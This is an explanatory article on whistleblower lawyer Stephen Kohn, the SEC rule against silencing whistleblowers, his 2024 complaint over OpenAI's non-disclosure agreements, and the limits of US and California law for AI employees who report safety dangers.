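# Stephen Kohn on legal protection for AI lab whistleblowers

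## Stephen Kohn and the law against silencing whistleblowers

Stephen M. Kohn is an American lawyer who represents whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing or danger inside an organization, usually the one that employs them. In 1988 he, Michael Kohn and David Colapinto founded the Washington law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto and the National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit that gives whistleblowers legal help and campaigns for laws to protect them. Kohn now chairs the center. For most of his career his clients came from places such as nuclear plants, banks, military contractors and the FBI. In 2024 he began representing one or more anonymous whistleblowers from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and applying the same whistleblower laws to AI laboratories.

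Kohn has dealt with secrecy contracts since the start of his career. In 1985, a year after finishing law school, he published a litigation manual for environmental and nuclear whistleblowers. One of his firm's first clients was Joseph Macktal, an electrician at the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, which a forerunner of the engineering company KBR was building. Macktal had lost his job after raising safety concerns, and his settlement barred him from taking those concerns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that oversees nuclear plants. He dismissed his lawyers, hired Kohn's firm and made the agreement public. After an appeal to a federal court, the Labor Department voided the settlement, and the Commission prohibited such terms across the industry. Later clients included Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker who exposed tax evasion through the Swiss bank UBS and received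 $104 million from the US tax authority in 2012. Kohn's handbook for general readers, *Rules for Whistleblowers* (2023), follows two earlier guides of the same type.

Kohn's role in writing the laws he uses is harder to establish. The Center lists among its victories the whistleblower provisions of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that protects employees of publicly traded companies who report certain frauds and securities violations. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Rule 21F-17 Violations* calls the firm "the team behind Rule 21F-17", the federal rule against silencing whistleblowers that much of his later work relies on. The firm has filed reports and petitions on whistleblower rules, as anyone may, but a government agency wrote and adopted this one. Newspaper reports from 2014 support a narrower claim, that Kohn filed a complaint about a company's secrecy forms a year before the agency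 brought its first case over such a form.

### Contracts that keep employees quiet

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) bars a person from revealing specified information, such as a customer list, a chip design or the contents of an internal interview. A non-disparagement clause bars them from criticizing a company, even when they rely on public facts. An engineer who has signed only an NDA could quote a published accident report and call the company reckless, but the same remark would breach a non-disparagement clause.

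Companies have real secrets to keep, and most such contracts have nothing to do with hiding wrongdoing. They become a problem when the wording is broad enough to cover a report to the government. A court might well refuse to enforce such a clause, but the employee who signed it may not know this, and has to weigh the risk of legal bills, a lawsuit and a lost job against the chance that the company is bluffing. The clause can therefore work without the company suing anyone. Tim McCormack, a lawyer who specializes in whistleblower cases, told the Washington Post that one such form was "mostly about trying to scare someone into not talking." Higham (2014) first described the form in the Post, in *Lawsuit brings to light secrecy statements required by KBR*. When a clause deters people this way, it leaves very little evidence, because no agency can count the reports they decided not to make.

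### How the SEC pays for information

The rule against such clauses is part of a whistleblower program run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that enforces the laws protecting investors. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US law, created the program to receive tips from whistleblowers, protect them and pay them.

A case begins when someone sends the SEC information about a possible violation of the securities laws. The sender may stay anonymous, but under the U.S. Code an anonymous tipster who wants to claim an award must have a lawyer and must give the SEC his or her name before the agency pays. The SEC may not disclose anything that could reasonably identify the tipster, unless a public proceeding requires it to tell the defendant. It may also share the information in confidence with prosecutors and other regulators. SEC staff decide whether to investigate. If the information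 leads to a case that ends in monetary sanctions of more than $1 million, the tipster can claim a whistleblower award of 10 to 30 percent of the money the government collects. If several people qualify, they split that share. The award comes from a fund financed by lawbreakers' penalties.

Suppose the SEC orders a company to pay $20 million and collects $15 million. The case qualifies for an award because the amount ordered exceeds $1 million, but the award is 10 to 30 percent of the amount collected, or $1.5 million to $4.5 million. The whistleblower would probably get the higher figure. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains that the agency presumes the full 30 percent where it does not expect that sum to exceed $5 million, provided that the whistleblower took no part in the misconduct, did not delay unreasonably and did not interfere with the company's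 own reporting system. The SEC can still pay less if the whistleblower gave little help. If the government collects nothing, the whistleblower gets nothing, as happened with one award in fiscal 2025.

Whistleblowers must also give their information to the SEC itself, early enough for it to be useful. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the SEC's denial of an award to a man who had told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*. He did not approach the SEC until its investigation was well under way.

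Few tips to the SEC lead to an award. The agency received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, some 12,000 of them from two people. That year it awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275. Those awards were mostly for tips from earlier years, so the figures do not give a success rate. Awards had totaled $600 million in fiscal 2023 and $255 million in fiscal 2024, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Program Sees Dramatic Drop in 2025 Award Payouts*. They have since become more frequent again. In *SEC Continues Flood of Whistleblower Awards*, Smoak (2026) counted fourteen award orders in the last nine days of September 2026, the largest batch so far since a long quiet period ended.

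Lawyers in this field commonly work for a share of the award and charge nothing if there is none. If the fee were one third, the lawyer in the example above would earn $1.5 million. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto advertises its help in winning SEC awards, and Smoak's article comes from the blog of another firm that represents whistleblowers. Kohn therefore has a financial interest in the programs he praises and wants Congress to copy, so his claims about how well they work need support from someone without that interest.

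### Rule 21F-17(a) and the KBR order

Awards cannot draw information from people who believe a contract forbids them to speak. The SEC addressed this in Rule 21F-17(a), which took effect in August 2011. The current text appears in *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The rule forbids anyone to "take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. It gives one example, "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement", and makes an exception for certain information that lawyers hold about their clients.

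The rule applies to any "person", so private companies can break it too. But it covers only direct contact with the SEC about possible violations of securities law. It does not protect an employee who takes the same facts to a newspaper.

The SEC first used the rule against the wording of a confidentiality agreement in April 2015. KBR, a large military contractor based in Houston, regularly investigated complaints from its staff, some of them about possible securities violations. Its investigators had witnesses sign a form at the start of an interview. The form, reproduced in the SEC's *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015), barred witnesses from discussing "any particulars regarding this interview" or its subject matter without "the prior authorization of the Law Department", and said they could lose their jobs if they did. An employee who had described a suspected fraud to a KBR investigator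 therefore needed permission from KBR's lawyers to discuss it with the SEC.

The SEC knew of no employee whom the form had stopped from coming forward, and no case in which KBR had enforced it. It still found a violation, because threatening to fire employees for talking without clearance was enough to impede them. When it announced the case, the SEC (2015) cited a "potential chilling effect" on employees' willingness to report. KBR's vice president of litigation had told Higham that the company received many unfounded complaints and wanted to keep them from circulating. After the settlement, KBR (2015) maintained that it had only ever meant to protect the confidentiality of its internal investigations, but the SEC read the rule as applying regardless of that intention.

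KBR paid $130,000, a small sum for a company that had won nearly $40 billion of federal work in Iraq and Afghanistan. It also added a passage to the form stating that employees may report possible violations to any government agency without asking the Law Department beforehand or telling the company afterwards. KBR agreed to make reasonable efforts to contact the employees in the United States who had signed the old version since August 2011 and send them a copy of the order, so people who had kept quiet because of the form would learn that it did not bar them from making such reports.

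Kohn came to the case through Harry Barko, a former KBR contract administrator in Iraq. Barko had sued KBR and its former parent Halliburton in 2005, alleging that they had inflated the cost of laundry and other services on military bases. He sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud in federal contracts. Barko's lawyers found the secrecy forms among the evidence in that suit. In a sworn deposition in February 2014, a KBR lawyer confirmed that employees needed the general counsel's approval to discuss their interviews, and said that the company had received nearly 1,000 tips about one military contract alone. Two weeks later Kohn complained to the SEC and the Justice Department. In March the Post published a further report, *SEC has opened investigation into KBR, whistleblower's lawyer says* (Higham, 2014), which relied on lawyers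 in the case.

The SEC named no complainant in its order. The Washington Times (2015) reported that Barko's complaint had triggered the investigation but gave no source, though the dates make this likely. Kohn's firm also maintains that the case "set a precedent", which is true only in a loose sense. KBR settled without admitting or denying the findings, and according to a footnote in the order, those findings bind nobody else. Other companies learned from the order how the SEC read its rule, but no judge had endorsed that reading. The order by itself could not have earned anyone an award, because the penalty was far below the $1 million threshold.

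### Private companies and a second regulator

In September 2023 the SEC (2023) announced that Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company in Nebraska, had also broken the rule. Monolith was privately held, unlike KBR, which traded on the New York Stock Exchange. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company* describes Monolith as the first private company, other than brokers and investment advisers, to face such a charge. The case matters for AI because OpenAI was also privately held when Kohn's clients complained about it in 2024.

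Monolith's contract was milder than KBR's. Employees who left could take part in government investigations, but they had to give up any award. They could not "recover money damages or other individual legal or equitable relief" from the agency concerned, according to the wording quoted in National Law Review. The Kohn firm says twenty-two former employees signed. The SEC treated the loss of this financial incentive as an impediment in itself. Without admitting or denying the findings, Monolith paid $225,000 and notified the people who had signed.

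The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates the markets in futures and other derivatives, has a similar rule and award program. In June 2024 it charged Trafigura, a commodities trader, in what it called its first case against a company for impeding whistleblowers (CFTC, 2024). Between 2017 and 2020, Trafigura's employment and separation agreements had prohibited staff from sharing confidential information with third parties, with no exception for regulators. Kohn represented a whistleblower in the investigation, according to *Trafigura Whistleblower Disclosure Leads to $55 Million Enforcement Action by CFTC* (Schweller, 2024), an article on a news site that advertises Kohn's handbook. Trafigura paid $55 million, but the sum also settled charges of trading on misappropriated information and manipulating a fuel oil benchmark, so it doesn't show what the NDAs alone would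 have cost. An award of 10 to 30 percent of the whole amount would be $5.5 million to $16.5 million, but neither the CFTC nor Schweller mentions one.

Two CFTC commissioners objected to the NDA charge. Pham (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham Regarding Settlement Order with Trafigura Trading*, complained that the agency had reinterpreted a seven-year-old rule without warning. She had repeatedly asked for the contracts at issue and received two. One was a job offer letter that required written approval before disclosure but also contained two clauses cancelling any term that broke the law. The other was a separation agreement that required the departing employee to cooperate with government investigations. Trafigura had never enforced the confidentiality terms, and Pham thought the CFTC was fining the company over boilerplate.

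The other objector, Commissioner Mersinger, disputed the meaning of "action". A&O Shearman's *CFTC Resolves First Action for Impeding Whistleblower* summarizes her argument that the CFTC's regulations define an action as a court or administrative proceeding, and an unenforced employment agreement is not one. That definition is the CFTC's, but the SEC's rule also refers to taking "any action", and its only example is enforcing a contract or threatening to. A company could argue that merely having employees sign a contract is not an "action" under the SEC's rule either. KBR, Monolith and Trafigura all settled, so none of them put the argument to a judge.

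## The 2024 complaint against OpenAI

OpenAI's contracts with its staff became news in May 2024, when Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on the papers that employees had to sign when they left. According to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024), OpenAI could take back vested equity, the stake in the company that an employee had already earned, from anyone who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Warren and Trahan, two Democrats in Congress who later wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a lifelong ban on criticism for employees who signed, with the loss of all vested equity for anyone who broke it.

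Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left OpenAI in April and refused to sign. He told the New York Times that the equity he stood to lose was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Altman wrote on X that he "did not know this was happening" and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Even if that is true, an employee with most of his wealth at stake would have to take an unlikely threat seriously. OpenAI then dropped the clauses from future contracts and released former employees from them, according to the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). The release did not cover agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticize each other.

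In June Kokotajlo and other AI employees published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. Kohn's firm instead filed a confidential complaint with the SEC. Kohn writes in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that one or more current or former OpenAI employees had asked the firm whether the company's NDAs were legal. The complaint asked the SEC to investigate the NDAs and any misconduct the NDAs might have kept employees from reporting. On July 1 Kohn sent a follow-up letter to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair. The Washington Post published the letter on July 13. Charles Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, had received a copy, and his office passed it to other news organizations. His staff told the Associated Press that legally protected whistleblowers had provided the letter, according to the AP report that ABC News published as *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate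 the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

The letter is public, but the complaint and the contracts attached to it remain confidential. Those contracts may not be the ones Vox described. In a passage quoted by Legal Dive, Kohn wrote that employees had signed the agreements "to obtain employment, severance payments, and other financial consideration", so his exhibits seem to include more than exit papers. Outsiders have to judge the contracts by his paraphrase, and exact wording can matter a good deal. In the Trafigura case, Commissioner Pham objected to the charge partly because one of the contracts cancelled any term that broke the law, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's contracts had a similar clause.

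### The four alleged violations

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four violations of Rule 21F-17(a), the SEC's rule against impeding reports. For each, Kohn's letter cited earlier SEC orders. All of those orders were settlements, so no judge had tested them.

**No exemption for reports to the SEC.** OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses allegedly did not exempt reports of securities violations. An employee who took such a clause literally would expect to breach it by telling a regulator that the company had misled its investors, since that is a form of criticism. Kohn cited a 2022 order against Brink's, which transports cash in armored trucks. Brink's required employees to promise not to give confidential information to outsiders without written permission, with $75,000 in damages for a breach, and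 it paid $400,000 to settle. Brink's also left out an exemption for the SEC, but its case was mainly about confidentiality, not criticism. The SEC's 2016 order against NeuStar, a technology company, would have served Kohn better. NeuStar's severance agreements forbade former employees to disparage the company, even to regulators, and it paid $180,000.

**Company consent.** Kohn also alleged that employees needed OpenAI's permission before they could give confidential information to federal authorities. An employee who asked for permission would reveal the planned report to the company and lose the anonymity that the SEC's program offers. This allegation has the best support in the earlier orders. KBR's interview form also required company permission. Guggenheim Securities, a brokerage that paid about $209,000 in 2021, had told staff in its compliance manual not to contact any regulator without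 approval from its legal or compliance department. BlueLinx, a building products distributor, had a similar requirement in its severance agreements. If Kohn paraphrased OpenAI's terms accurately, they closely match the terms in those orders.

Nicodemus, in *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights*, describes a related complaint that is not among the four, that OpenAI's agreements also required employees to notify the company when they communicated with regulators. The SEC had already objected to a similar term at the video game company Activision Blizzard, which had departing employees promise to tell it if a regulator contacted them, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024). In 2023, Activision paid $35 million to settle that charge and another about its disclosures to investors.

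OpenAI allegedly required employees to keep the contracts themselves confidential. That would make an illegal clause hard to expose, because the contract is the main evidence. It would also keep employees from safely showing a term to a colleague to find out whether it was normal. Kohn cited the SEC's January 2024 order against J.P. Morgan Securities, which paid $18 million. The firm had asked clients who received a payment or credit from it to keep the agreement and the facts behind the dispute secret. The clients could answer the SEC's questions but could not contact the agency first.

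The J.P. Morgan case is the loosest of the four comparisons. The people who signed were customers, not employees, although this matters little legally because the rule protects any "individual". The bigger difference is that the clients could not volunteer the facts of their own complaint, whereas Kohn described a duty to keep a contract secret. An employee under that duty alone could still report a fraud, but could not hand over the contract that discouraged others from reporting it.

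The last allegation is that OpenAI required employees to give up any whistleblower award. Someone who signs such a waiver takes on all the risk of reporting with no prospect of payment. The waiver could also make it harder to find a lawyer, since there would be no award to pay the fee. Kohn could cite five orders on this point. In the earliest, from 2016, BlueLinx paid $265,000. It had let departing employees file complaints with the SEC, but they had to waive any resulting award to get their severance pay. If OpenAI's terms were as Kohn described them, this is nearly the same violation.

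Unlike OpenAI, all five of those companies traded on a stock exchange. Kohn could have answered that objection by citing Monolith, a privately held company that settled over an award waiver in 2023, but he left it off the list.

### Punishing terms already dropped

Kohn asked the SEC to require OpenAI to hand over every contract containing an NDA for inspection, and to tell all past and current employees about the violations and about their right to report to the SEC. He also asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for the improper agreements and direct it to correct the "culture of secrecy" that its contracts had created.

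Law360 reports that the first request covered severance and investor agreements as well as employment contracts. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*, the fine was to apply to each improper agreement separately. It is hard to estimate the total from the earlier orders, because the SEC settled each case for a single sum. BlueLinx's penalty came to roughly $1,700 for each of the approximately 160 people who had signed its agreements, while J.P. Morgan's came to about $50,000 for each of at least 362 clients.

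Whether anyone received a whistleblower award would also depend on the size of the fine. KBR, BlueLinx, Guggenheim and Brink's all paid too little to pass the $1 million threshold. Kohn's firm asked for whistleblowers who report illegal NDAs to receive awards, in a fact sheet summarized by Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024). A large fine could therefore benefit both Kohn's clients and his firm.

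By July 2024 OpenAI had begun to change its contracts. Kohn wrote of its "prior NDAs", and Law360 could not establish whether they were still in effect. Kohn argued that the SEC should punish the company anyway, citing the precedent of KBR, which paid a penalty even though it had agreed to fix its form and contact the people who had signed it. He also argued that a penalty would warn other AI companies.

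Kohn's argument for notifying employees is stronger than his argument for a fine. Someone who signed a restrictive contract in 2022 does not learn that it is unenforceable just because new recruits get a better one. The release that OpenAI gave former employees in May 2024 freed most of them to criticize the company, but an employee could read it and still believe that reporting to the SEC required permission. The argument for a fine depends on how much it would deter other companies, and the KBR case is weak evidence of deterrence. It was well publicized in 2015, yet the SEC was still finding similar clauses at other companies nine years later.

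Kohn's fourth request is the hardest to turn into an order. The SEC can have a company rewrite a clause and send out notices, then check that it has done so, but it has no obvious way to check whether the company's culture welcomes criticism.

### From protecting investors to AI safety

The letter's larger purpose was to make it easier to report dangers from AI. Kohn wrote in his public statement that without whistleblowers the government would be handicapped in policing the technology, "risking catastrophic disaster". The rule he relied on covers only reports of possible securities violations, but he offered two ways to connect that rule to AI safety.

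Kohn cited Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed in October 2023. The order made every federal agency responsible for reducing the risks of AI, and Kohn told Gensler that it required "nothing less" than swift enforcement against the industry. This argument was weak even in 2024, because a president cannot add to the powers that Congress has given the SEC, and the passage on enforcement that Kohn cited was about applying existing laws on matters such as fraud and discrimination. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but this did not affect the complaint's legal basis, Rule 21F-17(a).

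The other was a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1513(e). It provides for up to ten years in prison for anyone who knowingly harms a person, including by interfering with their job, in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offense. It covers all federal crimes, so it reaches much further than securities law, but it was an awkward fit for a complaint about contracts. The statute punishes retaliation against someone who has already reported, whereas the OpenAI clauses allegedly kept people from reporting. Federal prosecutors, not the SEC, would have to bring the case. The information must also concern a possible crime, and building a dangerous AI model may not be one.

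The SEC can do little about a danger to the public unless investors were misled about it. The Washington Post reported on July 12, 2024, that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its model GPT-4o to meet a launch date. If OpenAI had assured investors that the tests were thorough, an employee who knew otherwise might have had evidence of securities fraud, even though the company was private. But the SEC would have had little to charge if OpenAI had told investors exactly how short the tests were, although the danger to the public would have been the same.

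The SEC's earlier interest in OpenAI followed this logic. According to a report republished by the American Bankruptcy Institute, the agency opened an investigation after OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid". The SEC's job is to police candor toward investors rather than the safety of AI models. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a policy brief, says that staff therefore have to "attempt to make their concerns relevant to SEC legislation".

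The complaint could nevertheless have helped people whose concerns were only about safety. A clause that forbids all reports to the government also forbids reports of securities fraud, so the SEC can act against it whatever the employee wanted to report. The remedy can also cover reports that have nothing to do with securities. KBR's revised form, for example, allowed employees to report possible violations to any government agency, not just the SEC. A similar order against OpenAI would have removed a contractual obstacle for someone who wanted to warn the Department of Energy, for instance, but it would not have given that person an award or stopped OpenAI from firing them.

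Securities law may soon cover more of what OpenAI does. In June 2026 the company confidentially filed plans to sell shares to the public, according to Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its major risks to investors, so an employee who knows of a serious hidden danger is more likely to have information the SEC can use.

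### OpenAI's response and its new policy

Responding to the complaint, OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Washington Post that "our whistleblower policy protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures" and that the company had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Her statement bears on the first of the four allegations but does not directly address the consent requirement, the secrecy of the agreements or the waiver of awards.

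Five senators led by Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, wrote to Altman on July 22, asking him not to enforce the non-disparagement agreements and to remove any other terms that could penalize employees for raising concerns. In their *Letter to OpenAI*, they noted that the company required its suppliers to have non-retaliation policies and channels for whistleblowers, and asked whether OpenAI had them too. Kohn thought this was "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024).

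Grassley's questions were closer to Kohn's complaint. In a letter of August 1, after two conversations between his staff and OpenAI's, Grassley (2024) asked whether the company had removed the restrictive terms and requested copies of the new agreements. He asked how many employees had sought OpenAI's permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it. He also asked how many SEC investigations it had faced in that time, and set a deadline of August 15. The question about permission was useful because the answer could show whether the consent requirement had been applied in practice. But a count of zero would have been hard to interpret, because people who are afraid to report do not ask for permission either.

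OpenAI published a three-page whistleblower policy that October. OpenAI (2024) said in it that the company did not prohibit anyone from reporting to the SEC or other agencies, or from giving them documents. A much longer version followed in January 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote that employees are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without notifying the company in advance, and promised not to retaliate against those who do so in good faith. These authorities include Congress and the attorney general of California.

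The new policy also makes AI safety concerns a separate category. The compliance team reviews them with experts and can take them to senior leadership or a board committee, though OpenAI does not call this a formal investigation. Under the 2024 version, if an employee objected to a product launch but alleged no misconduct, the concern would have gone to the team responsible for the launch.

Of the items on Kohn's list, the policy deals clearly with reports to the SEC and company consent. Its main text does not mention whistleblower awards or specify whether employees may show their contracts to others. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive published by any leading AI company and finds that it addresses 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations significantly or in part. But the policy isn't a contract, and AIWI doubts that an employee could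 enforce its promises in court where they go beyond what the law already requires. The policy also doesn't make clear what the agreements themselves now contain. When it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. The researchers deny sharing any outside the company, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. OpenAI's January policy promised freedom to report to public authorities but listed unauthorized disclosure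 to third parties as misconduct.

### No public outcome at the SEC

Kohn told the Washington Post in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint. The response could have been anything from an acknowledgment to a request for more documents. The SEC told reporters that it does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists. As of early December 2026, no charge, settlement or penalty over OpenAI's agreements is public. The Information mentioned the complaint in an article about the January 2026 policy but reported no result.

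The SEC issued its KBR order a little over a year after Kohn complained about that company. The OpenAI complaint is now about two and a half years old, and Gensler left the SEC in January 2025. The SEC may have closed the matter without announcing it, or it may still be investigating. It generally has five years from a violation to seek a penalty, so it could still bring a case over agreements OpenAI was using in 2024.

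## What existing law offers an AI employee, and where it stops

Kohn advises whistleblowers to report confidentially to a government agency and stay anonymous as long as they can. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee* sets out a procedure for AI company employees based on this advice. The employee hires a lawyer, who files an anonymous report with the SEC or the CFTC and handles all later contact with the agency. According to the guide, an NDA does not prevent such a report because of Rule 21F-17(a).

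### Why Kohn prefers secrecy to publicity

Kohn thinks most people picture whistleblowers as figures like Edward Snowden and Daniel Ellsberg, who gave secret government documents to the press. In an interview with Conrad (2023), *Stephen M. Kohn Explains How to Successfully Bring a Whistleblower Suit*, he calls such cases "one in a thousand". He says a client whose name gets out "may get blacklisted for life". In his largest case, the whistleblower received more than $150 million, and the company could not retaliate because it never knew that anyone had reported it. He also tells clients to hurry, because someone else with the same evidence may file first and take the award.

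Kohn made a similar argument about technology workers on a 2023 podcast, after Frances Haugen's public disclosures about Facebook. He said people who go public deserve support but often "just get crushed because they're vulnerable" (Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, *Whistleblower Attorney Examines Facebook Whistleblowing Aftermath*, 2023).

Kohn thinks that going to the press should not count against a whistleblower. In 2022, his firm and his center, the National Whistleblower Center, petitioned the SEC over its treatment of people who take their evidence to the news media. The center's *Supplement to Request No. 4-783* (2022) argues that the agency's policy must respect the First Amendment. *Don't Forget to Tip the Tipster* (Schepis, 2025) also criticizes the SEC for failing to reward people who went to the media first. Kohn's advice, however, concerns what is safest under the current rules.

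The best argument for secrecy is that a company can't fire someone it can't identify, even where the law gives no protection. But staying hidden may be hard in an AI laboratory. If six people have seen a test result and the SEC asks for the file, the company can start guessing who reported it. Kohn also oversells the route. "Whistleblowers can't lose", he said on the podcast, but in fiscal 2025 the SEC turned down more than five award claimants for each one it paid. His examples are clients who won, and he has a business interest in his advice because anyone who follows it needs a lawyer like him.

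### A danger that breaks no law

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). They objected that ordinary whistleblower laws protect only people who report lawbreaking, while many of the dangers they feared were "not yet regulated". They wanted to be able to raise concerns with the public as well as inside their companies, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024).

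Suppose an engineer at a privately held AI company in California tests a new model before its release. She finds that a user can bypass its safeguards with prompts and have it carry out cyberattacks that would each cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds protections that she thinks are easy to get around, and goes ahead with the release. It has followed its published safety rules and told its investors nothing false. She believes the model is dangerous, but she can't name a law that anyone has broken.

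Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, describe a similar case in which the company also misrepresents its test results in public. They find it "highly uncertain" that the company has acted illegally, and doubt that an employee fired for telling the government would have any legal recourse. The engineer here has a weaker case because the company has not publicly misrepresented its results.

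### Dodd-Frank and the order of reporting

The Dodd-Frank Act forbids employers to retaliate against whistleblowers. An employee who is fired for reporting can sue in federal court for reinstatement and twice the lost pay, and the SEC can take action against the employer.

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this Dodd-Frank protection covers only people who report to the SEC, because Congress had defined a whistleblower that way. Paul Somers, a vice president at a real estate company, had told senior managers that he suspected securities violations. The company fired him before he had told the SEC anything, so Dodd-Frank did not protect him.

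If the engineer tells only her manager, she is in the same position as Somers. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages early internal reports, but an employee who reports internally and not to the SEC has no claim under Dodd-Frank. The National Whistleblower Center's *Stop Crippling Delays in SEC Dodd-Frank Program* calls the Somers ruling "devastating" and supports a bill to reverse it.

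Writing to the SEC would not help her much either. She needs a reasonable belief that her information relates to a possible securities violation, and a dangerous model is not one. Her position improves if the company told investors that nobody had managed to get past the safeguards, because her test results then point to possible fraud. The Court explained in *Digital Realty* that Dodd-Frank also covers someone who has reported to the SEC and then suffers retaliation over a separate internal complaint. Sending her results to the SEC confidentially before she complains to her manager can therefore give her legal protection if the company retaliates over that complaint, which is a good reason to follow Kohn's advice even if no award is likely.

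The Kohn firm's guide includes "underlying safety concerns" in its list of possible violations, although a safety concern on its own breaks no securities law. The guide also notes that the SEC program may cover a private company that has filed a Form D, the notice for a securities sale exempt from registration. This matters because private AI companies raise money through such sales. But a Form D shows only that a company sold securities, and the engineer would still need evidence that it misled the buyers.

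*Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* points out an odd result of this dependence on fraud. Employees of a company that makes no public promises about safety have no broken promise to report, so they are less protected than employees of a company that breaks its promises.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the share offerings

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act would have suited Somers better, because it protects employees who report to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress, but he had missed the 180-day deadline for complaining to the Labor Department. The act covers reports of securities fraud, bank fraud and violations of SEC rules. It also covers reports of mail and wire fraud, which need not involve investors. An employee who reported that a company was lying to customers about safety tests to sell them a model might therefore qualify.

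The engineer doesn't qualify, because her employer is private and she has no fraud to report. In 2014 the Supreme Court extended the act to employees of private contractors that work for public companies, but lower courts have generally read that ruling narrowly. The act therefore doesn't necessarily cover employees of an AI company just because it has a publicly listed customer.

Sarbanes-Oxley already covers staff at Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft because those companies are public. By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both confidentially filed plans to sell shares, but a confidential filing is a draft for the SEC to review and does not bring a company under the act. Coverage begins when the company registers its shares or has to start filing public reports. From then on, an OpenAI employee who told a manager about suspected fraud would have federal protection without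 having gone to the SEC first.

A share offering would also turn more safety problems into possible securities violations, because the company would have to describe its risks to investors. Courts have sometimes found it misleading to present a problem that has already occurred as only a possibility. If the engineer's company warned investors that criminals "could" one day get past its safeguards when its own tests showed that they already can, she might have a securities violation to report. If it described the test results accurately, she would again have no such violation to report.

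### What she may hand over

To make her case, the engineer would probably need to show someone the test results, which the company may regard as a trade secret. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives her immunity under trade-secret law if she discloses such a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, or in a document filed under seal in a lawsuit. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, competitors or the public.

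Another limit of the immunity matters more to her, which is that the disclosure must be solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law, and she doesn't suspect one. Even a confidential meeting with a government official could therefore leave her open to a trade-secret claim. She could reduce the risk by describing the danger without handing over the method behind it. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* suggests that a finding of substantial risk may not be a trade secret even when the testing process is. The immunity also doesn't stop the company from firing her.

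Some AI employees don't know that they are allowed to go to the government. One survey respondent quoted in the same brief said that doing so would have breached their confidentiality agreements. Another thought that anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent concerns, though they would have preferred a more structured channel. These individual answers don't show how common either view is.

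### State law in California and New York

California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report suspected violations of law to the government or to a supervisor. An employee whose suspicion is reasonable can be protected even if she is wrong about the law, but the engineer suspects no violation. Most other states offer her little more. Forty-four recognize a "public policy" exception to an employer's usual freedom to fire people, but courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific violation of a statute, according to *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*.

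California went further with SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI had urged the state to protect warnings about public safety even when no company policy is violated. SB 53 protects some warnings about lawful conduct. A developer of the most powerful models may not punish certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with a similar safety role and the authority to investigate.

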